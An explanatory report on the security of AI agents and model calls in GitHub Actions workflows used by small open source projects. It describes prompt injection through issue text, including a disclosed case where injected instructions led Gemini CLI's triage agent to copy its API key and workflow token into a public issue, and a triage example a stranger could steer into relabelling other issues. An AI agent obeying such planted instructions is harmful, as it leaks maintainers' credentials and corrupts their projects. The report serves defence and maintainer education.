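# Security risks when under-resourced open source projects automate with AI agents

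## How small projects came to run AI agents on GitHub

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Much of it is on GitHub, a website that stores each project's files in a repository. Anyone with an account can take part, mainly by opening an issue, which reports a fault or asks for a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. A maintainer, who reviews changes to the project and publishes its releases, reads both and decides what to do with them.

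Since 2025, a growing number of maintainers have given part of the work of reading issues and pull requests to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or edit issues. The agent starts automatically when somebody opens an issue or a pull request. While it works, it holds credentials for the repository and reads text, much of it written by strangers. Under-resourced projects have no paid security staff and are usually run by volunteers or by researchers on grants. While a company can have a security team protect its credentials, these projects depend on the settings in a single file, which their maintainers have often copied from elsewhere.

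### From a new issue to a finished run

That file is a workflow. It lists the steps GitHub runs when a given event, called the trigger, occurs, such as a new issue. Each step either runs a short script or calls an action, a reusable component such as Anthropic's claude-code-action. Steps are grouped into jobs. According to GitHub's documentation, all the steps in a job run on the same machine, so a later step can use whatever an earlier one left there.

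GitHub opened its automation service, GitHub Actions, to the public in November 2019. It soon became the dominant automation service on GitHub, according to *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (Onsori Delicheh, Cardoen and colleagues, 2026). For most of its history, projects used it for predictable tasks such as compiling code, running tests and publishing releases.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a repository that uses an agent for issue triage, which means sorting, labelling and answering newly reported issues. GitHub finds the workflow that this event triggers and gives it the details, including the issue's title, body and author's name. GitHub then issues a workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN), a temporary credential that lets the running workflow read or change the repository, and starts a job on a temporary machine. The token works only for that repository and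 expires when the job finishes. On GitHub's own machines, it lasts at most six hours.

The machine then runs the steps in order, one of which calls the action that starts the agent. The agent receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's issue, and chooses actions such as reading a file, searching older issues, adding a label or posting a reply. When the last step finishes, the job ends and the token expires. On many projects, all of this happens before a human looks at any of it.

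Besides the workflow token, a workflow can use secrets, which are credentials the maintainer has stored in the repository's settings. An agent nearly always needs one of these, an API key for calling the AI company's model, and the company charges the project for calls made with it. Some repositories also store a package publishing token there. Anyone with that token can upload a new release to a public registry such as PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and other people's computers will install it.

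### Four questions for reading a workflow

Here is a short triage workflow. It is an invented example, and the action it calls does not exist.

```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: example-org/triage-agent@v1
        with:
          api_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_API_KEY }}
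          prompt: |
            Read the new issue and give it one label:
            bug, question or documentation.
```

A maintainer with no security training can get a long way with a file like this by asking four things about it:

- Who can start it?
- Whose text does it read?
- What may it change?
- Which secrets are within reach?

Anyone with a GitHub account can start this workflow, because anyone can open an issue in a public repository. The file has no guard, meaning a check that stops people without the required permission from starting the model. Triage largely requires this openness, because an agent that ignored strangers would ignore most bug reports. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) described new rules that let an organisation decide which people, roles, apps and events can start workflows. These rules suit workflows meant for colleagues better than those meant for the public.

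The stranger also supplies text that the agent reads. The maintainer wrote the prompt in the file, and it contains no outside text, but the agent has to read an issue to label it. Depending on its tools, it may also read comments, older issues or web pages, which outsiders may have written too.

The `permissions` block sets what the workflow may change. The token can read the code but not alter it. It can also write to issues, so besides adding labels, the agent could post comments and rewrite or close issues. If the agent went wrong, the project would have to clean up its issue list, but its code would be untouched.

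The workflow uses two credentials, the model API key and the workflow token. Someone who stole the key could run up a bill with it. Whether the agent can access the key depends on how the action's developers have separated it from the agent's tools, which the workflow file doesn't show. A publishing token would make the risk much greater, but this workflow doesn't have one.

The answers also matter in combination. An agent that can read a credential and post a public comment can leak the credential. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI workflows, uses programmer Simon Willison's 2025 term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The harmless example above has all three to a small degree. A dangerous workflow differs from it mostly in how much the token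 may change and what else the project keeps among its secrets.

The `@v1` at the end is a label that the action's owner can move to new code at any time, so the answers to the four questions can change while the workflow file stays the same. Pinning fixes the action to one exact version, so later changes do not arrive automatically. This protects a project if someone takes over the owner's account, but it also keeps out security fixes until somebody updates the line.

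### A model that answers and a model that acts

Some workflows that use a language model contain no agent and only send text to the model and get text back. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions, most of them from GitHub's marketplace. It classed 160 as agentic, meaning that the model could do things such as edit files, run commands or post comments. Another 572 used a language model without such powers, and 301 used no language model at all. A model-assisted program sorted the actions by reading their published descriptions, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Still, among published actions that use a language model, non-agentic ones seem to be much more common.

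A plain call is safer, but not automatically safe, because the workflow still has to do something with the answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a workflow from OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. One job gives the title and body of a new issue to the model and asks for suitable labels. A second job applies those labels with an ordinary script. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore influence a repository either by steering an agent that has tools or, even if the model has none, by shaping a reply that a script then acts on.

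In this case the script only adds labels, so a manipulated reply does little harm. It could do more harm if the script used the reply to decide what to merge or publish. A review of such a workflow has to check what both the model and the steps after it can change.

### Script injection and prompt injection

An outsider's text can compromise a workflow in two ways. The older one, script injection, doesn't involve AI. It happens when a workflow pastes the text into a script and runs it as part of that script. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that a workflow file can contain placeholders for details of the event, such as a pull request's title, which GitHub fills in before the script runs. If the placeholder is inside the script, the title becomes part of the code, so whoever wrote it can add commands. GitHub warns maintainers to distrust titles, bodies, labels and messages, as well as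 less obvious fields like branch names and email addresses.

Script injection through GitHub Actions workflows still happens. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data that involved no AI model. One of the project's workflows started whenever anyone commented, and it put the comment's text straight into a script. An attacker used this to publish a malicious release to PyPI through the project's own release process.

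Maintainers can fix script injection mechanically by passing outside text to the script as a separately stored value, so the computer never treats it as code. A scanner can find the unsafe pattern, and correcting it removes the vulnerability.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an outsider's text as an instruction instead of treating it as data. It needs no special characters or programming. Wang and colleagues note that the attack works through meaning, whereas script injection has to produce valid code. The model receives both the maintainer's request and the stranger's issue as language, and has to infer from context which to follow. Workflow authors can't separate the two as firmly as they can separate data from a script by storing the data as a value. Marking off the outside text and warning the model about it helps to some degree.

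Isbarov and colleagues write that the leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in the body of an issue or pull request. This is a good reason to use a recent model, but it doesn't justify giving the model a publishing token, because resistance is imperfect and an attacker can try as often as the trigger allows. In February 2026, an issue containing injected instructions started a chain of events that ended in an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool.

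The two weaknesses can occur in the same file, and fixing one does not fix the other. A maintainer who moves the issue title out of every script still has to deal with the agent that reads the title two lines further down.

### Why one trigger has a bad name

Workflows for pull requests pose an extra difficulty because a pull request contains code as well as text. Outside contributors normally make their changes in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and submit the pull request from there. GitHub provides two triggers for these workflows, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, which differ more than their names suggest.

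With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. Because an outsider may have rewritten that file, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. With `pull_request_target`, the run gets the secrets and a token that can write, because GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's main branch, which the outsider cannot change. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* calls this arrangement safe by default because the run executes no code from the outsider's fork.

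Labelling pull requests is a good use of it. The vendor RunsOn publishes a sample workflow that chooses labels according to which files a pull request changes. The workflow gets the list of files from GitHub and never downloads the contributor's code. It takes its labelling rules from the project's own branch, so a contributor cannot rewrite them.

The trouble starts when a maintainer needs a credential to test the proposed change. The obvious solution is to have the privileged workflow fetch and run the outsider's code, which gives that code access to the project's secrets. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security for the Python Software Foundation and PyPI, insist that the maintainers who made this mistake were not careless, and that "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one."

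AI review pushes projects toward the risky `pull_request_target` trigger because an agent needs its model API key, which is a secret, and `pull_request` withholds secrets from forks. When Isbarov and colleagues set up Google's review workflow for their tests, they had to switch its trigger to `pull_request_target` before it could review an outsider's pull request. A volunteer who wants automatic reviews for new contributors will have the same problem and make the same switch.

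GitHub has been trying to limit use of the pull_request_target trigger. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger from 2 December 2026 unless their owners had explicitly allowed it. GitHub had first planned the change for 2 November, and it scheduled two two-hour trial blocks between those dates so that maintainers could see what would break. An organisation on a paid plan can set its policy once for all its repositories, but on the free plan, as Fiedler and Larson note, someone has to set it for each repository separately.

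The block will probably prevent many accidents, but it does not cover the triage workflow shown above, because that workflow starts when someone opens an issue and the default policy applies only to `pull_request_target`. GitHub warns that any event that runs with secrets can create the same vulnerability if the workflow fetches and runs untrusted code, and it gives workflows started by comments as an example. Prompt injection does not even require running untrusted code, because the agent only has to read untrusted text.

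### Who looks after these projects

All of this assumes that somebody has time to read a workflow file carefully, and many maintainers are volunteers. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of corporate users, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024, and 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*).

The same 60% figure appears in newer writing, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, a blog post, quotes it from a 2025 report on burnout by Miranda Heath, a psychologist and doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, Heath reviewed academic literature, analyzed 57 pieces of community material, and talked with seven developers. These methods help explain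 why people burn out but could not produce a new percentage, so the 60% very likely comes from Tidelift or a similar survey. It is known with some confidence that most of the maintainers who answered one survey in 2024 were unpaid.

Two other sources describe a similar situation without giving numbers. Tech.eu's *The World of Open Source Europe report 2025* (2025) includes a complaint that too many critical projects have only one or two maintainers, who are often unpaid. The Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) describes small teams and individuals with limited time and resources behind software that governments, researchers and companies use every day.

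The evidence for research software is more limited and comes from one field. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) draws on five years of unitaryHACK, an annual event at which quantum computing projects offer bounties to outsiders who resolve their open issues. Between 2022 and 2026, the projects listed 812 bounties, which yielded 417 distinct tasks in 110 repositories. Maintainers in this field evidently have a steady supply of work they would gladly hand to someone else. But a survey of maintainers received only 7 to 14 responses a year, and projects that join a hackathon are presumably among the more active ones, so the result may not hold for a genetics lab with one programmer.

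Companies fund open source, but little of the money goes to maintainers. ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions* reports that maintainers receive 4% of companies' direct funding, while contractors receive more than half. Some newer funds, such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, are meant for smaller projects. In April 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, also committed $120,000 over twelve months to smaller projects that it depends on. Spread over many projects, that sum would pay for very little security work in each.

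Alpha-Omega, a fund for open source security, supports the positions of two security specialists at the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson. This funding has given them time to analyse attacks, help other maintainers through incidents and remove dangerous triggers across the foundation's repositories. Even so, in November 2026 Larson was still moving the last few repositories of the `python` organisation off insecure triggers, so a volunteer working in their spare time is unlikely to finish similar work.

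### Why they hand the work to an agent

Before agents, projects automated issue management much less often than testing. In an early 2025 survey by Onsori Delicheh and colleagues, 91.2% of respondents said they used workflows to run tests frequently or nearly always, while only 36.7% used them at least sometimes to manage issues. An ordinary script can do little more than add a label when a keyword appears. Deciding whether a report describes a real fault, or repeats one from last year, requires software that can interpret the text.

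Meanwhile, maintainers have more to read. They need time to evaluate, integrate and support each contribution, as *You can contribute if you* (2026) observes in a study of projects' rules on AI, and a contributor with a language model can now produce one in minutes. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the influx to a flooding attack on a server. It cites complaints including one from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable." Anyone on the internet can also send such reports to a project with one maintainer, which lacks Linux's corporate backing and full-time engineers.

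Some projects have responded with rules that require contributors to disclose their use of AI, take personal responsibility for what they submit, or avoid AI altogether. Such rules are easy to write, but someone still has to read each submission to check that it complies. The other obvious response is to have a model read submissions first, and respected institutions recommend something similar. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Linux Foundation wrote that many manual elements of running open source projects "can and should be automated."

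The flood of machine-written reports gives maintainers a reason to install an agent, but the agent then handles the same inbox they had stopped trusting. The flood also shows that hostile or worthless text takes almost no effort to produce and send.

Price is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. GitHub runs workflows for public repositories on its own machines for free, so the main expense is the model. AI companies have reduced that expense too. GitHub made its Copilot assistant free for maintainers of popular open source projects when it went on general sale in June 2022, and Anthropic and OpenAI later started their own programmes for open source maintainers. These offers favour projects with many users, so a small academic package may not qualify. They also cover the model but not the security review that running it unattended would require. It is hard to say how many maintainers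 adopted an agent because of a free offer. More plausibly, the offers got people used to the tools, and adding an agent to a workflow was then a small further step.

### How workflow files spread

A maintainer who tries an agent rarely writes the workflow from scratch. GitHub offers templates, which are workflow files published to be copied, under the Actions tab of every repository. AI companies publish templates in their documentation or in an examples folder next to their actions. Other projects' workflows are public and easy to find by searching. Coding assistants will also write a workflow on request, in the style of the files they were trained on.

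The survey by Onsori Delicheh and colleagues at the University of Mons in Belgium is again the best evidence on how people choose among these. They invited 3,500 people who had recently worked on workflows and analysed 419 complete answers, received between 23 January and 6 March 2025. Respondents could name as many methods as they liked.

| Starting point for a new workflow | Used at least sometimes |
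| --- | --- |
| Nothing (written from scratch) | 89.3% |
| Someone else's workflow | 89.0% |
| A template from outside GitHub's gallery | 65.6% |
| Another source, such as a forum | 65.2% |
| A tool such as Copilot | 39.4% |
| A template from GitHub's gallery | 37.0% |

Nearly all respondents copy from other people's workflow files, and nearly all also write files from scratch. The sample leans heavily toward experts. Invitees had to have made ten changes to workflow files, at least one of them in the previous three months, and 65.4% of those who answered called themselves very familiar with the system. This group also had more than four times the odds of writing from scratch. The survey did not include volunteers who edit workflows only once a year, who would presumably copy more.

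The 37% figure for GitHub's gallery looks low. The survey paper suggests that the gallery's templates meet too few needs; at the time it held 174, only five of them under automation. But the figure probably understates the gallery's reach. If one project takes a template and three others copy the file from that project, the survey counts those three as starting from someone else's workflow. A setting in an official template can spread widely this way, and people who copy it later may not know where it came from.

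People copy mostly for control and convenience. Among respondents who pasted commands into a workflow when they might have called an action, 73.3% said that copying gave them more control or flexibility, 59.6% said it was more convenient, and 52.8% had not found a suitable action. Only 10.6% cited trust as a reason for avoiding actions, though 63.7% of all respondents rated security as very important in a workflow. Copying is still understandable, since the copied file already works somewhere.

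Getting a workflow to work is tedious. Respondents complained that they could hardly test one without running it for real, and one warns colleagues to expect about thirty attempts. Someone who has been through that will be reluctant to reopen the file to tighten its permissions. A workflow copied from a template also has no link to the original, so it doesn't receive later corrections.

Duplication is common in workflow files, and Cardoen, Mens and Decan (2026) study it in *An Empirical Analysis of Code Clones in GitHub Actions Workflows*. Workflow files also had weak settings years before anyone could buy an agent to run in them. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues examined 2.7 million workflow files and reported excessive permissions and exposed secrets.

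The survey closed just before the AI companies released their own actions, so its figure for tools must be out of date. One respondent had already described the new way of working: "CoPilot suggested it, I approve it, then I copy/paste it." Someone working this way may be the only person who reads the file, and may not know what to look for.

### How many workflows run an agent

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code for workflow files that refer to the three best-known actions. They found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. Anthropic's action accounts for nearly nine in ten of these, so a weak setting in one of its examples could be copied into many more workflows than the same setting in one of Google's.

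These are counts of files, and a repository can have several. Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted actions from 10,792 repositories, and confirmed 496 exploitable weaknesses in them. At the same ratio of files to repositories, the roughly 34,000 files in the September search would come from about 27,000 repositories. This rough figure could be too high, because some of the files will be abandoned experiments or workflows that their owners have switched off. It could also be too low, because some projects start an agent with a direct command instead of an action, and a search for the action's name misses them.

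Knowing that a workflow references the action also tells us little about how exposed it is. Many of these workflows run only when a maintainer asks for help in a comment, so a stranger cannot start them, but others run on every new issue from anyone. The counts also don't separate companies' repositories from volunteers'. Identifying the exposed workflows requires opening the files and reading the settings, and for many small projects the place to begin is the template they started from.

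## GitHub's template for summarising new issues

Many small projects adopted `summary.yml`, a template GitHub published in starter-workflows, the repository behind its template gallery. The template posts a short AI-written summary under each new issue. This is among the least risky tasks a project could give a language model, but until late February 2026 the template contained a flaw that could let a stranger run commands on the machine running the workflow.

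### What the file does

A new issue starts the workflow. The first step downloads the repository's files. The second uses GitHub's `ai-inference` action to send the issue's title and body to a model, with a request for a one-paragraph summary. The third runs a one-line script that posts the model's answer as a comment on the issue.

Anyone with a GitHub account can trigger this workflow. The file has no guard. Wang and colleagues list `ai-inference` among the widely used actions with no setting for one, so a maintainer who wants a guard has to write it into the workflow.

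The danger in this template came from its third step, which used the model's output without checking it. The model only received and returned text. It was not an agent and could not run commands, open files or edit issues, so a maintainer who had read about the dangers of AI agents could reasonably have thought the template was safe.

### How the answer got into the script

The older version of the template put the placeholder for the model's answer inside the script, between quotation marks. As in any script injection, GitHub replaced the placeholder with the text before passing the script to the shell, the program that runs its commands. The shell could not distinguish the template author's words from the model's, and used only the quotation marks to determine where the comment began and ended.

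The summary was enclosed in single quotation marks, which are the same character as a plain apostrophe. If the summary contained the word "doesn't", the quoted text ended at the apostrophe and the shell tried to interpret what followed. With an innocent issue, the result was probably an error message and no comment. But if a stranger had written the issue to exploit this, the rest of the summary could contain commands, and the shell would run them.

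The stranger had to work through the model, since the issue itself never entered the script. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because a good summary repeats part of its source. The stranger only had to get certain text into the summary, which didn't require the model to do anything flagrantly wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed such files by hand and judged them exploitable. Their review establishes that the path existed, but how often an attack would succeed is unknown.

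The corrected version applies the usual remedy for script injection, which is to store the model's answer in a variable and put only the variable's name in the script. The shell parses the command before it substitutes the value, and then treats the value as text, so an apostrophe in the answer appears as an apostrophe in the comment.

The old file already stored the answer in a suitable variable, a few lines below the faulty one, but the script never used it. Perhaps the author started writing the safe form and didn't finish.

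A stranger can still influence the summary after the correction. A manipulated summary could mislead readers or include an unwelcome link, and it would appear under the name of the project's automation. But a maintainer can delete a bad comment, and the comment can no longer run anything.

GitHub had already published the remedy in *How to secure GitHub Actions workflows* (2023), which advised maintainers to pass untrusted text through variables and used an issue title as the example. In July 2025, GitHub described this type of fault as one of the most common vulnerabilities in the projects it hosts (*How to catch GitHub Actions workflow injections before attackers do*).

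The lapse most likely happened because the model's answer didn't look like outside text. The fields that GitHub tells maintainers to distrust are ones that people fill in, such as the issue's title and body, which the template kept out of its script. The model's answer seemed to come from the workflow itself, although a stranger had supplied most of the text it was based on.

### What the permissions held back

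The template gave its workflow token permission to read the code, write to issues and call models. A stranger who slipped commands into the script could therefore post comments, rewrite or close issues, and use up the project's allowance of model calls. They could not use the token to change the code or publish a release.

The template also gave attackers little to steal. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the manual for its code scanner, warns that injected code may expose the workflow token and any secrets the workflow uses. This workflow used the workflow token to call the model, so it needed no API key. The template handled permissions and secrets better than many workflows that maintainers write for themselves.

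But permissions limit only what the token may do on GitHub, so an attacker's commands could still have used the machine and its internet connection until the job ended.

They also don't fully separate one workflow from another. Projects often keep a cache, a store of files that their workflows reuse to save time. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the Cline attack, tampering with the cache linked an issue-reading workflow to the one that published releases. No such link is known in a project that copied `summary.yml`. Still, to know how much harm a copy could do, a maintainer would have had to check the project's other workflows too, which few people would think to do when adding a summariser.

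These limits also applied only to the template as published. The fault became more serious if a maintainer gave the token more permissions or added a publishing token to the same job.

### How GitHub promoted model calls in 2025

The template uses the workflow token to call a model, a feature GitHub (2025) made generally available on 14 April. A copy of the template was in circulation by 1 February 2026, so the template was most likely published between those dates.

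The April change removed an obstacle for small projects. Until then, a workflow that called a model generally needed a paid API key. Now GitHub Models, the company's service for calling models from several developers, accepted a credential that every workflow already had. In *Solving the inference problem for open source AI projects with GitHub Models*, a post from July 2025, GitHub promoted the service's free tier and the prospect of AI tools that projects could add with a "one-click install", and concluded, "The best API key is no API key!" That is largely true for security, because a project without an API key can't have one stolen.

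GitHub's tutorial *Automate your project with GitHub Models in Actions*, from the summer of 2025, also provided workflows to copy. One checks whether a bug report contains enough detail and, if it doesn't, posts a reply asking for more. Its script takes the model's answer from a variable, so GitHub's own material included the safe form that summer.

In August, GitHub addressed volunteers in *How GitHub Models can help open source maintainers focus on what matters*. It had surveyed more than 500 maintainers of leading projects about their AI needs, and 60% wanted help with issue triage, 30% with finding duplicates and 10% with spam. They also wanted AI to act as a second pair of eyes and intervene only when asked. Most of the workflows that followed ran automatically on new issues or pull requests.

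GitHub described these examples as "designed for you to easily copy and paste" and "safe to run". Three of them placed a model's answer directly in a script:

| Example in the August post | Did the model read a stranger's text? | What the script did with the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check whether an issue is complete | Yes | Posted it as a comment |
| Detect spam and low-quality contributions | Yes | Applied it as a label |
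| Welcome a new contributor | No | Posted it as a comment |

The first two had essentially the same fault as `summary.yml`. Their scripts were in JavaScript, where the problem also occurs, as GitHub had pointed out in its 2023 advice. The welcome message used the same unsafe construction, but its prompt contained nothing from the contributor, so a stranger had no obvious way to influence the answer.

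The prompt in the spam example told the model to reply with one of four fixed terms, such as "spam" or "ok". The script didn't check the reply and would use anything other than "ok" as a label. Checking the reply against the four terms would have stopped the workflow from applying unplanned labels. It would not have prevented the injection, because GitHub would already have pasted the reply into the script before the check ran.

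The post ended by advising maintainers to start with one workflow, keep people involved until they trusted the automation, adjust the prompts and monitor the results. The advice was sensible but did not cover text from strangers. About a week later, GitHub (2025) released two more actions for open source maintainers, one that assesses and labels issues and another that looks for spam in issues and comments. Neither needed an extra key.

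These workflows had narrow permissions and addressed a problem that maintainers had described themselves, so it would be unfair to say that GitHub pushed volunteers into danger. But maintainers had good reason to believe that GitHub had checked the examples, and they got either the safe form or the unsafe one depending on which page they happened to copy from.

### The correction and the 93 copies

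GitHub's Copilot flagged the fault before GitHub corrected the template. On 1 February 2026, it reviewed a pull request that added the workflow to a repository (Holt, 2026, *Add GitHub Actions workflow to summarize new issues*). Its comments warned of command injection and proposed using the variable, which the file defined but did not use.

In a third comment, Copilot wrongly objected that `models` was not a valid permission and suggested deleting the line. Deleting it would have stopped the workflow from calling the model, and GitHub had spent much of the previous year telling maintainers to add it. A volunteer reading the review would have had to work out which of the three comments to follow, since all were written in the same confident tone.

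GitHub corrected `summary.yml` in late February 2026, after other repositories had already copied it. When Wang and colleagues ran their scan, 93 workflows still had the older version, accounting for more than a sixth of the potential weaknesses they reported. They notified the affected repositories and recommended the new version.

Their paper lists the 23 repositories whose maintainers responded to reports of previously unknown weaknesses. Not all of these weaknesses involved this template. Ten of the repositories had fewer than ten stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Nine of the listed workflows look like copies of `summary.yml`, judging by their file names and the action they call. Their repositories had 374, 120, 81, 17, 9, 6, 4, 4 and 3 stars.

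Stars are a poor measure of how many people use a program, but projects with three or four rarely have anyone assigned to security. Even so, all nine maintainers accepted the report, and eight had fixed the workflow by the time the paper appeared. Four of the nine cases, including one in the project with three stars, were awaiting a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

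This is encouraging about the maintainers who answered but is little evidence about the rest, since most of the 93 copies are not in the list. Some of their owners may have quietly fixed or deleted the file, and others may have abandoned the repository long before.

No one has publicly reported an attack through one of these copies, and Wang and colleagues describe none. The copies' narrow permissions made them a fairly poor target. The lack of reports is only modestly reassuring, though, because a project with four stars might never notice that a stranger had briefly used its temporary machine.

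### After the model service closed

These workflows called GitHub Models, a service that no longer exists. GitHub closed it to new customers in June 2026, and GitHub (2026) scheduled short interruptions on 16 and 23 July to warn the remaining users. On 30 July, GitHub (2026) confirmed that nobody could use it any longer. An unchanged copy of `summary.yml` should now fail at its second step, before reaching the script, so the retirement has probably disabled more old copies than the correction did.

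For maintainers who want the missing summaries back, GitHub recommends Microsoft Foundry, a service that offers many models, or its own Copilot. The quickest repair is to replace only the step that calls the model, but in an old copy of the template that would bring the faulty script back into use. If the new service required an API key, the workflow would also hold a secret that the original template did not need.

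GitHub still provides security updates for the template repository, according to Project Awesome's *actions/starter-workflows*. The repository now also has a folder of templates for agents, which can do considerably more than write a summary.

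## Google's example workflows for Gemini

Google's examples gave the model tools from the start. In the summer of 2025, Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* introduced run-gemini-cli, an action that runs the coding agent Gemini CLI inside a GitHub workflow. Google had built the first workflows to handle the many feature requests in Gemini CLI's repository, and it published them after other developers asked for them. The workflows triaged issues, reviewed pull requests and carried out tasks that people requested in comments.

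Google offered the action for free, with generous quotas for the model, which suited projects without a budget. It also promised that maintainers could approve every shell command the agent might run, but this control did not work reliably until well into 2026. Maintainers could install the triage examples by running one setup command or copying three files, as Google's *Issue Triage Workflows* explains. By late April 2026, 1,197 repositories used the action, according to devops-actions' *Run Gemini CLI* (2026).

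### An agent that could publish its own credentials

In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a weakness in the triage workflow of Gemini CLI's repository. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* explained that the workflow put each issue's title and body into the agent's prompt. The workflow passed this text through variables, the usual remedy for script injection, but the model still read it and could follow instructions that a stranger had written there.

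The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token that could change issues and pull requests. One of its tools edited public issues, so the agent could also use it to publish those credentials.

Daelman tested this in a private fork with test credentials. An issue containing injected instructions led the agent to copy the model key and the workflow token into the issue's text. Daelman thought the Google Cloud token could have leaked the same way, but did not demonstrate it. The test did not measure how often the agent would obey such an issue. Google fixed its repository within four days of Aikido's report.

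### What outsiders can check of Aikido's claims

Aikido also wrote that the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it did not name them or describe their workflows. In the same post, Aikido acknowledged that only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some of the weaknesses required a collaborator's permissions to exploit. The five companies may therefore have had anything from a demonstrated leak to a file containing a risky pattern.

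Withholding names while companies repair their systems is normal practice. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reported that Aikido was holding back some evidence for this reason. But the article relied on Aikido's account, so it does not confirm the number.

Aikido sells a scanner for such weaknesses and recommends it in the post, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem look widespread. It also announces the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" of this kind of attack in the summary but writes "one of the first" in the body, and the demonstration took place in a private fork.

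Outsiders can check the part that matters most to a small project, because the post shows the relevant settings of Google's workflow. A volunteer can compare those settings with their project's copy of the workflow without knowing which large companies had the same problem. Aikido also released its detection rules, which anyone can run on their own files.

### A valid label on the wrong issue

A second weakness was in `gemini-scheduled-triage.yml`, an example workflow that Google published for others to use. It runs on a schedule, such as every hour, and picks up issues that have no labels or still need triage. Google's *Automation and triage processes* describes the equivalent workflow in Gemini CLI's repository as a fallback, so that no issue gets missed.

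The example has two jobs. The first collects the waiting issues and gives them to the model along with the project's labels. The model returns a list of issue numbers and the labels each should have. The second job, which has permission to change issues, applies the labels. Google withheld the workflow token from the agent's step and noted in a comment in the file that this step handles untrusted text.

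The second job checked that the labels were valid, but Wang and colleagues discovered that it did not check whether the issue numbers belonged to the issues the model had been given. A stranger with an issue in the batch could therefore try to make the model relabel another issue or pull request.

The workflow did not check the model's output against the task. Suppose the workflow gives the model issues 41, 42 and 43 to sort, and the model returns a label for issue 7. The answer has the right format and the label exists, but the answer must be wrong because issue 7 was not in the request. The first job had just compiled the list of issues, so the workflow only had to discard any answer about an issue that was not on it.

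The same check would catch an accidental error, such as a wrong digit in an issue number, but it would not stop one stranger's issue from influencing the labels on others in the batch, since the model reads them all together. Sorting issues one at a time would deal with both problems, because the model would read each issue separately and the workflow could take the number from GitHub, leaving the model to choose only the labels.

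In most projects, a wrong label is a nuisance that a maintainer can reverse. It matters more in projects that let a workflow with more permissions run on a pull request only after a maintainer has added a particular label. Wang and colleagues count such labels among the effective guards, but a label applied by the triage workflow could be mistaken for a maintainer's approval.

Wang and colleagues found more than 100 downstream workflows that used this example or a close variant, but a stranger may be able to exploit far fewer of them. They confirmed weaknesses in only 31 of the 244 workflows in their scan that called Google's action. Either many of the copies had protection that the example lacked, or the count of more than 100 came from a wider search.

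Two small repositories with confirmed weaknesses, one with five stars and the other with three, had other triage workflows that used Google's action. Both fixed the workflows after Wang and colleagues reported the problem.

### What the correction changed

Google revised its examples shortly after 24 April 2026, in a change called Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*. In the scheduled triage example, it mainly reduced what the agent could do:

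| Part of the example | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's tools | Three shell commands | Reading files |
| How the agent received the issues | In a variable | In a file |
| How the agent returned its answer | By running a shell command | As the action's ordinary output |
| Check that the labels are valid | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the issues were in the batch | No | No |

Removing the shell commands made the example safer, because an agent that can only read files has far fewer ways to do damage if a stranger steers it. But none of the lines Google added compares the returned issue numbers with the original list, so the change did not fix the fault that Wang and colleagues had reported, although they describe the example as fixed. Google may have added the check later. Maintainers who copied the example should look for the check in their own file, whichever version they copied.

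The prompt still includes a warning that the issues are "CONTEXT FOR ANALYSIS ONLY" and that the model must not treat them as instructions. Wang and colleagues do not count such warnings as a protection.

### The guard that each copier had to write

Google's action originally had no built-in check on who could trigger it. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for people with write permission, and a maintainer has to change a setting to allow anyone else. With Google's action, as with GitHub's `ai-inference`, the maintainer had to write a permission check into the workflow.

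To write that condition, a maintainer has to know which events a stranger can trigger, how GitHub records a person's relationship to the project, and where in the file the condition takes effect. Of the 881 workflows in which Wang and colleagues traced outside text to a model, only 56 had an effective guard of their own.

A built-in check on who started the workflow could have protected Google's examples for pull request reviews and tasks requested in comments, where a project can reasonably require that a maintainer make the request. It would have suited triage less well, which has to accept new issues from strangers. When triage runs on a schedule, the check would identify only the schedule, not the strangers who wrote the issues. Projects that copied the triage examples therefore had to rely on limiting the agent's tools, permissions and credentials, and on checking its answers.

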